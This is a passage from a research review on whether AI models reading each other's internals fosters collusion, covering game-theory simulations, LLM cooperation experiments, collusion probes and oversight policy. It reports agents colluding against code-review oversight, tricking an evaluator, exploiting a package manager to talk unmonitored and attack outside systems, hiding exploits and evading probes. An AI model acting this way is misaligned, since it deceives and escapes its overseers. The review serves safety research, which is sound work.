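Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to lead to more collusion among advanced language models too, but acknowledge a large gap between their programs and such networks. The specific thresholds probably don't carry over. A transparency of 0.48 means a program has removed about half of its uncertainty about which of eight known programs it faces. A language model's weights could take so many values that no comparable list exists. Another AI could also predict one important decision while knowing almost nothing about most of the weights.

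The simulations also leave out the hardest part of reading a network, which is predicting what it will do. Their programs may not know which opponent they face, but they can work out what each possible opponent would do, within the limits on proof length. An AI with a complete copy of another's weights knows exactly which network it has, but may not be able to predict that network's behavior.

Similarity may be more relevant to language models, since many AIs run on the same few models. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their opponent's decision-making was to their own and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, but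 never at 100%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. If the other player would otherwise defect, cooperating has the better expected outcome in that experiment when the chance is above 50%. Za, Panos and Čuhel similarly found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate because they expect the other player's decision to correlate with their own, not because they recognise themselves. The models cooperated as much with a stranger that seemed likely to decide the same way as with a copy.

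However, the models were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. In some tests, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to them. Models that respond to meaningless scores might collude without any real transparency, and a dishonest AI could exploit them by inventing a high score. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players.

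### What a game with two moves leaves out

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst one player can do to another is defect. A player can therefore always get at least 0, which is what it would get if neither player could read the other. Transparency can't make either player worse off in equilibrium, so simulations of this game can't show whether transparency would lead to successful threats.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three moves in which detecting similarities between programs lets one player threaten the other. Holding back has no effect on either player. A player who takes gains 1, and the other loses 2. A player who attacks loses 1, and the other loses 5. Without any signal, both players take, and each gets −1. Suppose the players' programs can detect whether they use any of the same moves. One player submits a program that takes, but attacks if the other program might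 take too. The other player's best response is to hold back and get −2, since taking would provoke an attack and result in −4. The threatener then gets 1 without having to attack.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, players can reach much the same range of deals as programs that read each other's code, including unequal ones. But under certain conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. For instance, copies must look at least as similar as any other pair, and a player must be able to look as different as possible whatever move it makes. The measure in the threat example breaks the second of these conditions, because a player that takes can't avoid looking similar to the threatener.

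The eight programs in the simulations can't make unequal deals of this kind because each always makes the same move in the same situation. None can offer to cooperate a third of the time and punish any program that refuses. If programs that could do this were available, more transparency might lead to hard bargaining instead of full cooperation.

The fairness result also requires that the effect of each player's move doesn't depend on what the other does, which is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not of most bargaining. In another example, two players that cooperate must also settle who gets 3 and who gets 1. Similarity can give both players a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't determine who should get the larger share. If both insist on 3, each gets 0, the same as if both had defected.

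## What experiments with AI systems show

Language models that can't read each other mostly defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. When the models played only once and couldn't make deals, the recent ones always defected. If models cooperate after reading one another, the reading may be why, unless something else also changed.

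Other changes can have the same effect. Tewolde and colleagues also let the models sign contracts to pay each other for particular moves, or hand their decision to a mediator whose full plan they knew in advance. These two methods worked best. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when partners kept changing. A mediator with a public plan works much like a readable program, but using one doesn't require looking inside a model. This supports the sceptics' view that AIs could reach binding deals without interpretability tools, at least if they have a mediator they trust.

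### Agents that learn while predicting each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied agents much simpler than language models. Two agents played a game many times and adjusted their behaviour after each round. Each could predict how the other was about to play. To keep them from predicting each other forever, Hutter made each agent choose without a prediction at least one time in a thousand.

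Four probabilities determined an agent's behavior: how often it predicted the other agent's move, and how often it cooperated after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and without a prediction. One setting of these probabilities gives Oesterheld's simulating program, which usually copies its rival's move, so the agents could have learned to cooperate in the way the theory describes.

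Simple learners always ended up defecting. They changed their numbers in whatever direction would have most improved their scores against the other's current behaviour. Even when Hutter started them close to the simulating program, cooperation began to break down after a few hundred rounds. Against an opponent that nearly always copies, an agent does slightly better by cooperating without checking first, but once it stops checking, its opponent gains by defecting.

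Hutter also tested agents that anticipated each other's learning. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the two agents' numbers and $V_A$ and $V_B$ their average payoffs. Instead of improving $V_A(\theta_A, \theta_B)$, agent A improves

$$V_A\big(\theta_A,\; \theta_B + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A, \theta_B)\big),$$

which is its payoff after B has taken a learning step. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B$ is the direction in which B would change its numbers to raise its own payoff fastest, and $\eta$ sets how far ahead A looks. Because B's step depends on $\theta_A$, A can behave in a way that leads B to learn cooperation.

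The agents played both the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken, the game in which two drivers race toward each other:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (or swerve) | 30 each | 30 each |
| One defects (or drives straight) | 40 for that agent, 0 for the other | 40 for that agent, 0 for the other |
| Both defect (or drive straight) | 10 each | −30 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that looked a moderate distance ahead almost always cooperated. In chicken, transparency helped much less. Two agents with $\eta = 3$ averaged about 21, hardly more than the 20 that simple learners got when one always swerved and the other never did. When an agent with $\eta = 3$ met one with $\eta = 1$, the first averaged 33 and the second 9.8. Looking further ahead wasn't always better, since an agent with $\eta = 10$ got nothing against one with $\eta = 1$.

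In one version, the winner learned to drive straight without predicting its opponent, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel. When both agents used a simplified version of the formula and looked far ahead, they could crash because each expected the other to give way, a small experimental example of incompatible commitments.

Each of Hutter's agents knew the other's parameters, payoffs and learning method, which is probably more than real AIs would know about each other. Cooperation was still hard to learn, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives this difficulty as one reason for showing agents only a single similarity score.

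### When only one side can read

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained agents to beat fixed opponents in a simulated football game. Agents that could see their opponent's internal state during play learned faster than agents that couldn't, and ended up beating the opponent by more.

Reading led to exploitation here, but the game allowed little else. Football is zero-sum, and the opponent could neither read the other side nor adapt. The result is most relevant to contests and hard bargaining.

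Casper and colleagues expect this kind of access to help defenders more than attackers, because developers can normally see inside their own models and outsiders can't. Two AIs that exchanged weights would each give up that advantage.

### Whether language models can predict what code will do

Programs used to be bad at reading other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the entries received each other's source code. The top three ignored the code and played at random.

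In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could predict how programs would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They took 239 programs from a public library and asked a model whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so the researchers also tested two disguised versions. In the masked version, they removed the comments and gave the strategies meaningless names. In the obfuscated version, they scrambled nearly every other name in the code as well. The table shows how often some of the models were right:

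| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering immediately | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently followed the logic of the code instead of relying on names. They were less accurate on the 85 programs that made random choices. Current models would probably do better, since the ones tested are from 2025 or earlier.

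However, the task was fairly easy. The programs averaged 76 lines, none was written to fool a reader, and the opponent was as simple as possible. An accuracy of 88% would also be too low for some purposes. In the earlier illustration of testing partners for deception, trusting a partner that passed an 88%-accurate test would lose 0.16 on average. All of these results also concern Python code rather than a network's weights.

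### Repeated games with open code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write programs to play against each other. Both players in each pair were copies of Kimi K2 given one of three instructions. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent, selfish agents were told only to maximise their score, and deceptive agents were told to mislead the opponent whenever it helped.

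The agents played two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid with a red coin and a blue coin. A player gets 1 point for taking either coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Each pair of agents played ten matches and wrote new programs for each one, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times.

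Before writing its program for each match, the agent, a language model, could read its opponent's program from the previous match. The new program also received the opponent's current code while running, but could examine it only with simple tools, such as searching for patterns in the text. The language model, which could understand code much better, therefore never saw the current version.

All three kinds of agents generally scored best against cooperative opponents. Selfish and deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game.

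Another model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics. It judged only 9.9% of the agents' responses from the second match onward to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly defended themselves against what they had read and sometimes copied it. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they made much use of feints, code written mainly to mislead. Selfish agents mixed attack and defence.

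In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent's program used a fixed rule to move toward a coin. It planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose its own move accordingly. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and describe the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". But the program it wrote contained no decoy, so any careful reader could see that it predicted the opponent's moves.

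Agents may have gained so little from deception partly because they were instructed to leave comments out of their programs, which removed an easy way to mislead a reader. An AI that could describe itself in its own words would have more opportunities to deceive.

Programs used their opponent's current code most in the first match and much less after that. Agents instead adapted between matches, using the opponent's last program and the record of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which doesn't require reading the opponent's code. In the Coin Game, programs mostly became more complicated.

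It is hard to say how much mutual reading contributed to cooperation, because every agent in these games could see its opponent's code and there was no group without access for comparison. The agents also met the same opponent repeatedly and ran on the same model, and either condition could have encouraged cooperation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs to see which agents would spread. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, and the outcome depended on the starting mixture. Open code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperative agents would win.

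The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperated with similar programs. Its programs looked for looser similarities than CliqueBot does and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two such programs could have cooperated without getting any information from each other's code.

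Only the simple learners in Hutter's paper failed to reach cooperation, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it as evidence that transparent learning agents in general don't. In both studies, access to the other side's decision procedure made cooperation possible, but how the agents used that access and what game they were playing mattered more.

### Strategies in plain language

In Glass's tournament, the strategies are short documents in ordinary English instead of programs. One player has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the first player's strategy implies. The players then swap roles. Glass assumes that extra units matter less to a player who already has many, and scores a payoff of $v$ as $\ln(1+v)$. Sharing then lowers the giver's score by 0.68 points and raises the recipient's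 by 3.43.

Nine strategies played each other and themselves:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the other would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the other is cooperative but not "overly generous" | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the other would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the other rewards cooperation with cooperation | 56.3 |
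| Anti-exploiter | If the other seems cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the other would cooperate among themselves | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | If the other's choice depends on whom it faces | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

The strategies that looked at the other player before deciding did best. The Selfish strategy came last because only the Generous strategy shared with it. The results hardly depended on which model did the reading. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of them.

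The cooperation coalition took from Generous and from four other strategies that Mirror shared with. Only Chivalry retaliated, and that loss was just enough to put the coalition behind Mirror. Glass also simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations. In about 80% of them, the coalition survived alongside Mirror and the conditional cooperator, and Generous died out. In the rest, Chivalry protected Generous and the coalition nearly disappeared. So readable strategies can cooperate with one another while exploiting a player that trusts everybody, unless enough of the others retaliate.

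Two features of the tournament make trust easier than it would be between real AIs. A strategy's document can't misdescribe how the strategy will act, because the language model carries out whatever the document says. When two Mirrors meet, their rule is equally consistent with sharing and taking, and they cooperated only because the language model chose sharing. DupocBot, by contrast, needed Löb's theorem to cooperate with its copy.

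The rules also banned secret handshakes, phrases that would let allied strategies recognise each other. AIs that wanted to form an exclusive coalition would probably use similar signals, so the tournament can't show how easily they could form one.

### Reading another model's reasoning

Kundu and colleagues tested what happens when models judge their own similarity to another model. They gave five models four sets of questions. They calculated a measured similarity score from the models' answers, usually by counting how often two models agreed. They also got a judged score by showing each model another's answers and written reasoning and asking how alike the two were. The models then played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they saw only the score.

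The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved on average, where 0% means mutual defection and 100% means full cooperation:

| Questions | With measured scores | With judged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% | 63% |
| Decision puzzles | 43% | 55% |
| Difficult exam questions | 2% | 62% |

On the exam questions, the models' answers differed so much that measured similarity scores led to almost no cooperation. But after reading another model's answers and reasoning, models judged it quite similar to themselves, which was enough for them to cooperate most of the time. When they saw only the answers, they judged it less similar.

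Reading therefore increased cooperation partly by making models overestimate how alike they were. The models still did better on average by cooperating, since most of them responded to a high score in the same way. But an AI trying to exploit another could write reasoning that sounded familiar and then defect. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar AIs might collude against their users.

### Passing activations between models

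The language models in all these experiments read text. But a model can also send some of its activations, the numbers it computes internally, to another model, which uses them in its own calculations without first turning them into words. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of this practice, calls it latent communication. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), for example, agents send activations from their last layer, and a small trained component adapts them for the receiver.

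*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) found that exchanging activations saved time and mostly improved results on ordinary tasks, but also made the systems less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training for the exchange was harmless.

The agents in that study were working together on a user's request, so it doesn't show whether sharing activations would help rivals reach a deal. A model can also use another's activations to improve its own answers without inspecting the sender or learning anything reliable about its aims. But the exchange makes the agents harder for people to oversee, because a monitor can't read messages that were never in words.

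The tools that turn activations into sentences come closer to letting one AI inspect another. But in the auditing test described earlier, the AI was working for researchers, not bargaining with the other model or deciding whether to cooperate with it.

### Collusion without looking inside

Models can learn to collude without access to each other's internals. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two agents running on the same model each check a piece of code for bugs. They exchange two rounds of short messages, then each accepts or rejects the other's work. Afterwards they find out whether they earned a reward and why, and each writes private notes that it can use next time.

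The researchers tested GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each model, they collected 15 pairs of agents that had begun to collude within ten tasks. Because the researchers selected only pairs that colluded, the number doesn't show how common collusion is. They then changed the incentives or replaced one agent with another that had no memory of the earlier tasks, and found that collusion could persist.

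This is close to the situation that worries people who want AIs to check each other's work. Hiding the models' weights from each other would have made no difference, because the agents had no weights to read and managed with short messages, feedback and memory.

Duclaux and colleagues mention a security incident described in August 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Nothing in Duclaux and colleagues' account suggests that the agents read each other's code or activations, so the incident is evidence that AIs can collaborate, but not that reading each other helps them do so.

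## Who should be able to read AI systems

A person who could read the agents that colluded while checking each other's code might have caught them. Interpretability tools could help people catch colluding AIs, but they could also help AIs collude, so researchers and developers have to decide who gets to use the tools.

Each of the four positions suggests a different policy. People who fear an AI coalition would keep interpretability tools away from AIs until humans have mastered interpretability. Those who worry about threats would mainly want to limit how firmly AIs can bind themselves. Those who think transparency prevents conflict would want developers to give AIs reliable ways to verify one another before AIs can do serious damage. Sceptics would tell researchers to carry on, because restrictions would weaken human oversight and hardly change what AIs can do to each other.

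### What people would lose with less interpretability

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes to look for collusion among agents. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents secretly worked together, then tested them on blackjack games in which colluding agents signalled to each other in public. On each of four open models, the best way of combining the agents' scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random case of collusion higher than a random honest one, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

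AI monitors that read only the messages could not tell the two kinds of game apart unless they had seen examples of similar signalling. When Claude Sonnet got examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of 20 colluding groups. The probes also partly worked on agents that had started colluding without being told to. In one set of these cases, the agents stated their arrangement in only 2 of 229 episodes.

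These results are weaker than they look because every colluder in the committee discussions had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published type of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the agents had read.

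Mohsin and Rahman also found signs of the agents' actual decisions. They gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join the plot. A probe trained on these choices told joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, even with the instruction removed. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the weights rather than stating it in a prompt, and the probes reached 0.995. This second test is closest to the case people fear most, an AI with an aim that nobody wrote in its instructions, although the probes may have picked up some other trace of the training.

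With one false alarm per hundred honest groups, the probe trained on agents' choices caught 45% of collusion attempts, while the best detector based on public positions caught 5%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder openly argued for the group's secret choice before the vote.

That probe would still be hard to use by itself. Suppose one group in a thousand colludes. Out of 100,000 groups, the probe would catch 45 of the 100 that collude and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Someone, probably another AI, would have to investigate all of them.

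Interpretability has a more mixed record at finding hidden aims. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model. The best additional tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but often lowered it on harder ones.

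*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that some current tools for reading activations do not clearly help AI investigators. But the activation-to-text tool did help the AI auditor in the test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Better behavioural tests could therefore replace some, but probably not all, of what interpretability offers people looking for hidden behaviours.

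Behavioural tests are a poorer substitute for interpretability tools when people want to know why a model did something. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation-to-text tools as common in pre-release audits. In one case from Anthropic, a model cleaned up after using an exploit, and the tool's text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Someone who saw only the clean-up could have taken it for tidiness. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, people without interpretability tools will know less and less about why models act as they do.

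### When the overseer is an AI

Letting only humans read AIs could keep these benefits and avoid many of the dangers, but AIs already do much of the reading. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. A monitor may therefore be closely related to the AI it watches.

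In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which discusses 29 research directions that might affect human survival, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggested that an AI helping to oversee other AIs might need access to their source code. Ordinary game theory assumes that players can think in private, so it doesn't cover the relationship between such an overseer and the AIs it reads. Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to work out how both sides would behave.

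They compared it to two countries full of each other's spies. If one begins to plan a trade embargo, the other finds out early and may give in or impose its own embargo first. Similarly, an AI whose overseer can read its plans has a reason to plan differently. It might give up on deceiving its developers, or look for a way to deceive them that the overseer would miss.

Critch and Krueger also warned that people could use the theory of mutually readable agents to help AIs coordinate with one another while neglecting coordination between AIs and humans. They described a harm more gradual than a violent takeover, in which AIs that worked together smoothly could exclude humans from productive work, leaving people poorer and less capable.

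The overseer might also side with the AI it reads. Hammond and colleagues include automated interpretability among the safety methods that rely on several AIs, and call for research into which of these methods best resist collusion. People may not notice if the overseer is dishonest or mistaken. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared AI systems' explanations of neural networks with those of human experts on six tasks. The systems' explanations seemed to agree with the experts', but this was poor evidence that the systems had done the work well. Often there is no agreed correct explanation to compare with.

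AIs may even get tools that work better for them than for people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes data-analysis models designed to be easy for AI agents to interpret, since existing ones produce charts and other output meant for humans. Using the new models improved four agents' scores on a data-analysis benchmark by 8% to 73%. The new models were simple statistical models, not language models, but if researchers took the same approach to neural networks, AIs might understand each other's internal workings better than their overseers did.

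Human and AI access can still be separated to some extent, because an AI that knows how an interpretability tool works also needs the other model's activations to use it. Outsiders can't get these from a closed model, so a sales agent can't run a probe on a rival company's agent over the internet, however much research is public. A monitor inside the developer's own systems can get them, so the separation is hardest within a single company, where AIs built from the same model inspect one another.

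Developers could make collusion easier to prevent by using simple tools where these are good enough. A probe has no aims, so it has nothing to gain from colluding with an AI. A language model that describes activations in sentences could find more than a probe, but it could also deliberately leave something out.

### Publishing the research or keeping the tools back

The table compares five options. Developers could combine several of them.

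| Option | Harm it reduces | Main cost | Who would object most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish interpretability work freely | Flaws in the tools that nobody notices | AIs and developers learn how to pass the tests | People who fear an AI coalition |
| Keep the strongest tools with human overseers | AIs using the tools to conspire or make threats | Outsiders have to trust the developers | People who want AIs to verify each other |
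| Limit what deployed AIs learn about each other | Collusion and credible threats | Conflicts that better information would have prevented | People who think transparency prevents conflict |
| Make AIs hard for anyone to read | A coalition that depends on inspection | People can't find hidden aims either | Nearly everyone, if humans can still learn to read AIs |
| Let AIs disclose information with humans taking part | Secret deals and conflicts over private information | Slower and less binding agreements | Sceptics, who doubt that the inspections would work |

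The work on collusion probes shows why researchers publish. Mohsin and Rahman built their test from the 50 committee scenarios that Rose and colleagues created. If one company had kept the scenarios and the detector to itself, it might have gone on trusting a tool that couldn't tell colluders from agents that had refused to collude.

But a published test is easier to cheat. Critch and Krueger compare safety tests to the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training. A system can do well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones. Similarly, developers who know every safety test may fix only the problems those tests detect. When the stakes are very high, Critch and Krueger think an AI's designers should never see some of the tests that decide whether it is released.

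AIs can also adapt to being read. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues told colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe then detected fewer of them at a fixed alarm threshold. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing their methods and results but withholding the exact probes, thresholds and test cases, which would preserve much of the benefit of outside criticism. This would not reassure people who fear a coalition of AIs, because a capable AI with access to another's activations could build its own probe from the published method.

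The second option, keeping the strongest tools with human overseers, goes further and is already partly in place for closed models. It would stop some AIs from using the tools against people or one another, but in practice the overseers would be people supervising AI monitors. Developers could make those monitors safer by having people choose the questions, letting the monitors report only to people, and giving them no way to exchange messages with the AIs they inspect. The code-checking agents learned to collude through messages, feedback and notes, so starting each inspection with a monitor that remembers nothing would also help.

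Outsiders would then have to take the developer's word for what the tools found. One remedy is the embedded evaluation that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose, in which independent evaluators work inside the company and check its safety claims. They would check, for example, whether the monitors can be trusted and would notice an AI secretly running on the company's own computers. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

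People who hope that AIs will verify each other would reject this option, since agents from rival companies would have no way to do it. It could also favour whoever had the tools. A developer could use them on a competitor's open model while keeping its own model closed, and the football experiments showed how an agent can exploit an opponent that can't read it back. Sceptics would add that the policy hinders outside research in order to prevent something that may never work.

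### Limiting what AIs learn about each other

Businesses have begun to keep their agents opaque for reasons unrelated to collusion. The specification Google published for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together, lists "Opaque Execution" among its principles. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, an agent can see a card describing what another agent does and how to reach it, and can follow the progress of a shared task. It can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The publisher O'Reilly says this opacity protects each agent's autonomy and its owner's intellectual property.

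This makes inspection harder but probably wouldn't stop collusion. According to O'Reilly, an agent using the protocol can still choose to reveal parts of its reasoning. In the simulations of partial transparency, the least cautious programs needed very little information about each other to collude. AIs may also find unintended ways to communicate. Rose and colleagues mention a recent incident in which agents in isolated test environments exploited a flaw in a package manager (software that installs other software) to communicate unmonitored, then coordinated attacks on outside systems.

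People would therefore also need to read what AIs send each other. Critch and Krueger suggest having a person occasionally check messages between two AIs during training and penalizing the AIs heavily if the person can't understand them. But this could teach the AIs to write messages that satisfy the person while hiding something else in the wording. A simpler first step would be to bar different companies' agents from exchanging activations, since a person can't read those at all.

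Other rules could limit what AIs do with the information they have. Hammond and colleagues propose restricting what kinds of commitments AIs can make and where they can make them, and point to efforts to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. They also suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, which would let the agent build a reputation without revealing how it works. An agent could also become known for carrying out its threats, but only if it accepted the losses from doing so and escaped punishment afterwards.

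People who think transparency prevents conflict would reject strict limits on AI systems reading one another. Such limits would also harm oversight if they covered AI monitors, but exempting monitors would bring back the risk that a monitor uses what it learns to collude.

### Making AIs hard for anyone to read

The coalition argument led to the more extreme suggestion of building AIs that even other AIs couldn't interpret. It applies only if people can't learn to read AIs but powerful AIs probably can. The uninterpretable AIs might then enforce the policy out of self-interest by stopping anyone from building readable AIs, which would be better at forming coalitions and could threaten them.

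Preventing AI systems from reading one another would make an AI's threats less credible if they depended on showing its goals to another AI. But it would not prevent every coalition, since copies of the same model could still predict each other, and other AIs could still rely on contracts, mediators or simulations.

Making AI systems unreadable would leave people unable to find hidden aims or work out why an AI had misbehaved. Developers might also have to train models to keep their activations from revealing anything to probes and other tools, a skill that would help a deceptive AI avoid detection. And if the method stopped people from reading AI systems but didn't stop stronger AIs, it would produce the situation it was meant to prevent.

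It would also be hard to know when to switch to this policy. A tool that fails today may work after another year of research, and AIs will do more of that research. Even people who fear a coalition would prefer readable AIs as long as humans might learn to read them in time. People who see transparency as a way to prevent conflict would object even if humans never learned, because the policy would also keep AIs from resolving disputes by showing each other what they want. Sceptics would object that the policy gives up a lot of oversight, possibly permanently, to guard against a coalition that may never form.

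### Disclosure in which people take part

Critch and Krueger thought that coordination methods that can include a human might be considerably safer in the long run than ones that leave humans out, though the methods available in 2020 didn't seem well suited to including them. For example, two companies' agents could negotiate a contract and agree on one question about each agent, such as whether it intends to deliver the goods. An independent inspector could run a suitable tool on both models and give the answers, in words, to both the owners and the agents. Attestation could show that the inspected models were the ones negotiating. The owners would then decide whether to approve the deal.

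Agent2Agent already has a small part of this. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that under version 1.0, an agent can stop mid-task and ask for authorisation. The request passes along the chain of agents that delegated the task until it reaches someone who can decide. But the protocol does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, so a person who approved one exchange of information might not know whether they had also approved the next.

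Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person is in control. Hammond and colleagues describe how, in 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Someone asked to approve a deal between two AIs may have more time but understand much less of what they are approving.

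Requiring human approval also makes commitments less binding, because the other side knows that a person could step in. Hammond and colleagues note that this gives owners a reason to leave people out. Weaker commitments are a drawback in a peace agreement but helpful when the commitment is a threat. Developers could therefore require a person's approval before an agent punishes anyone, while letting it make binding payments on its own. Threats would then be less credible, and ordinary deals would remain reliable.

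This option should appeal to people who want AIs to settle disputes peacefully, provided that the delays are short. People who fear threats could accept it if the inspections didn't help AIs prove that they would carry out their threats. People who fear a coalition of AIs might accept it too, but only if humans could understand what the AIs disclosed. Otherwise, developers would be building a way for AIs to trust one another and asking humans only to sign off at the end. Sceptics would doubt that today's tools could answer even the one agreed question, whether an agent intends to deliver.
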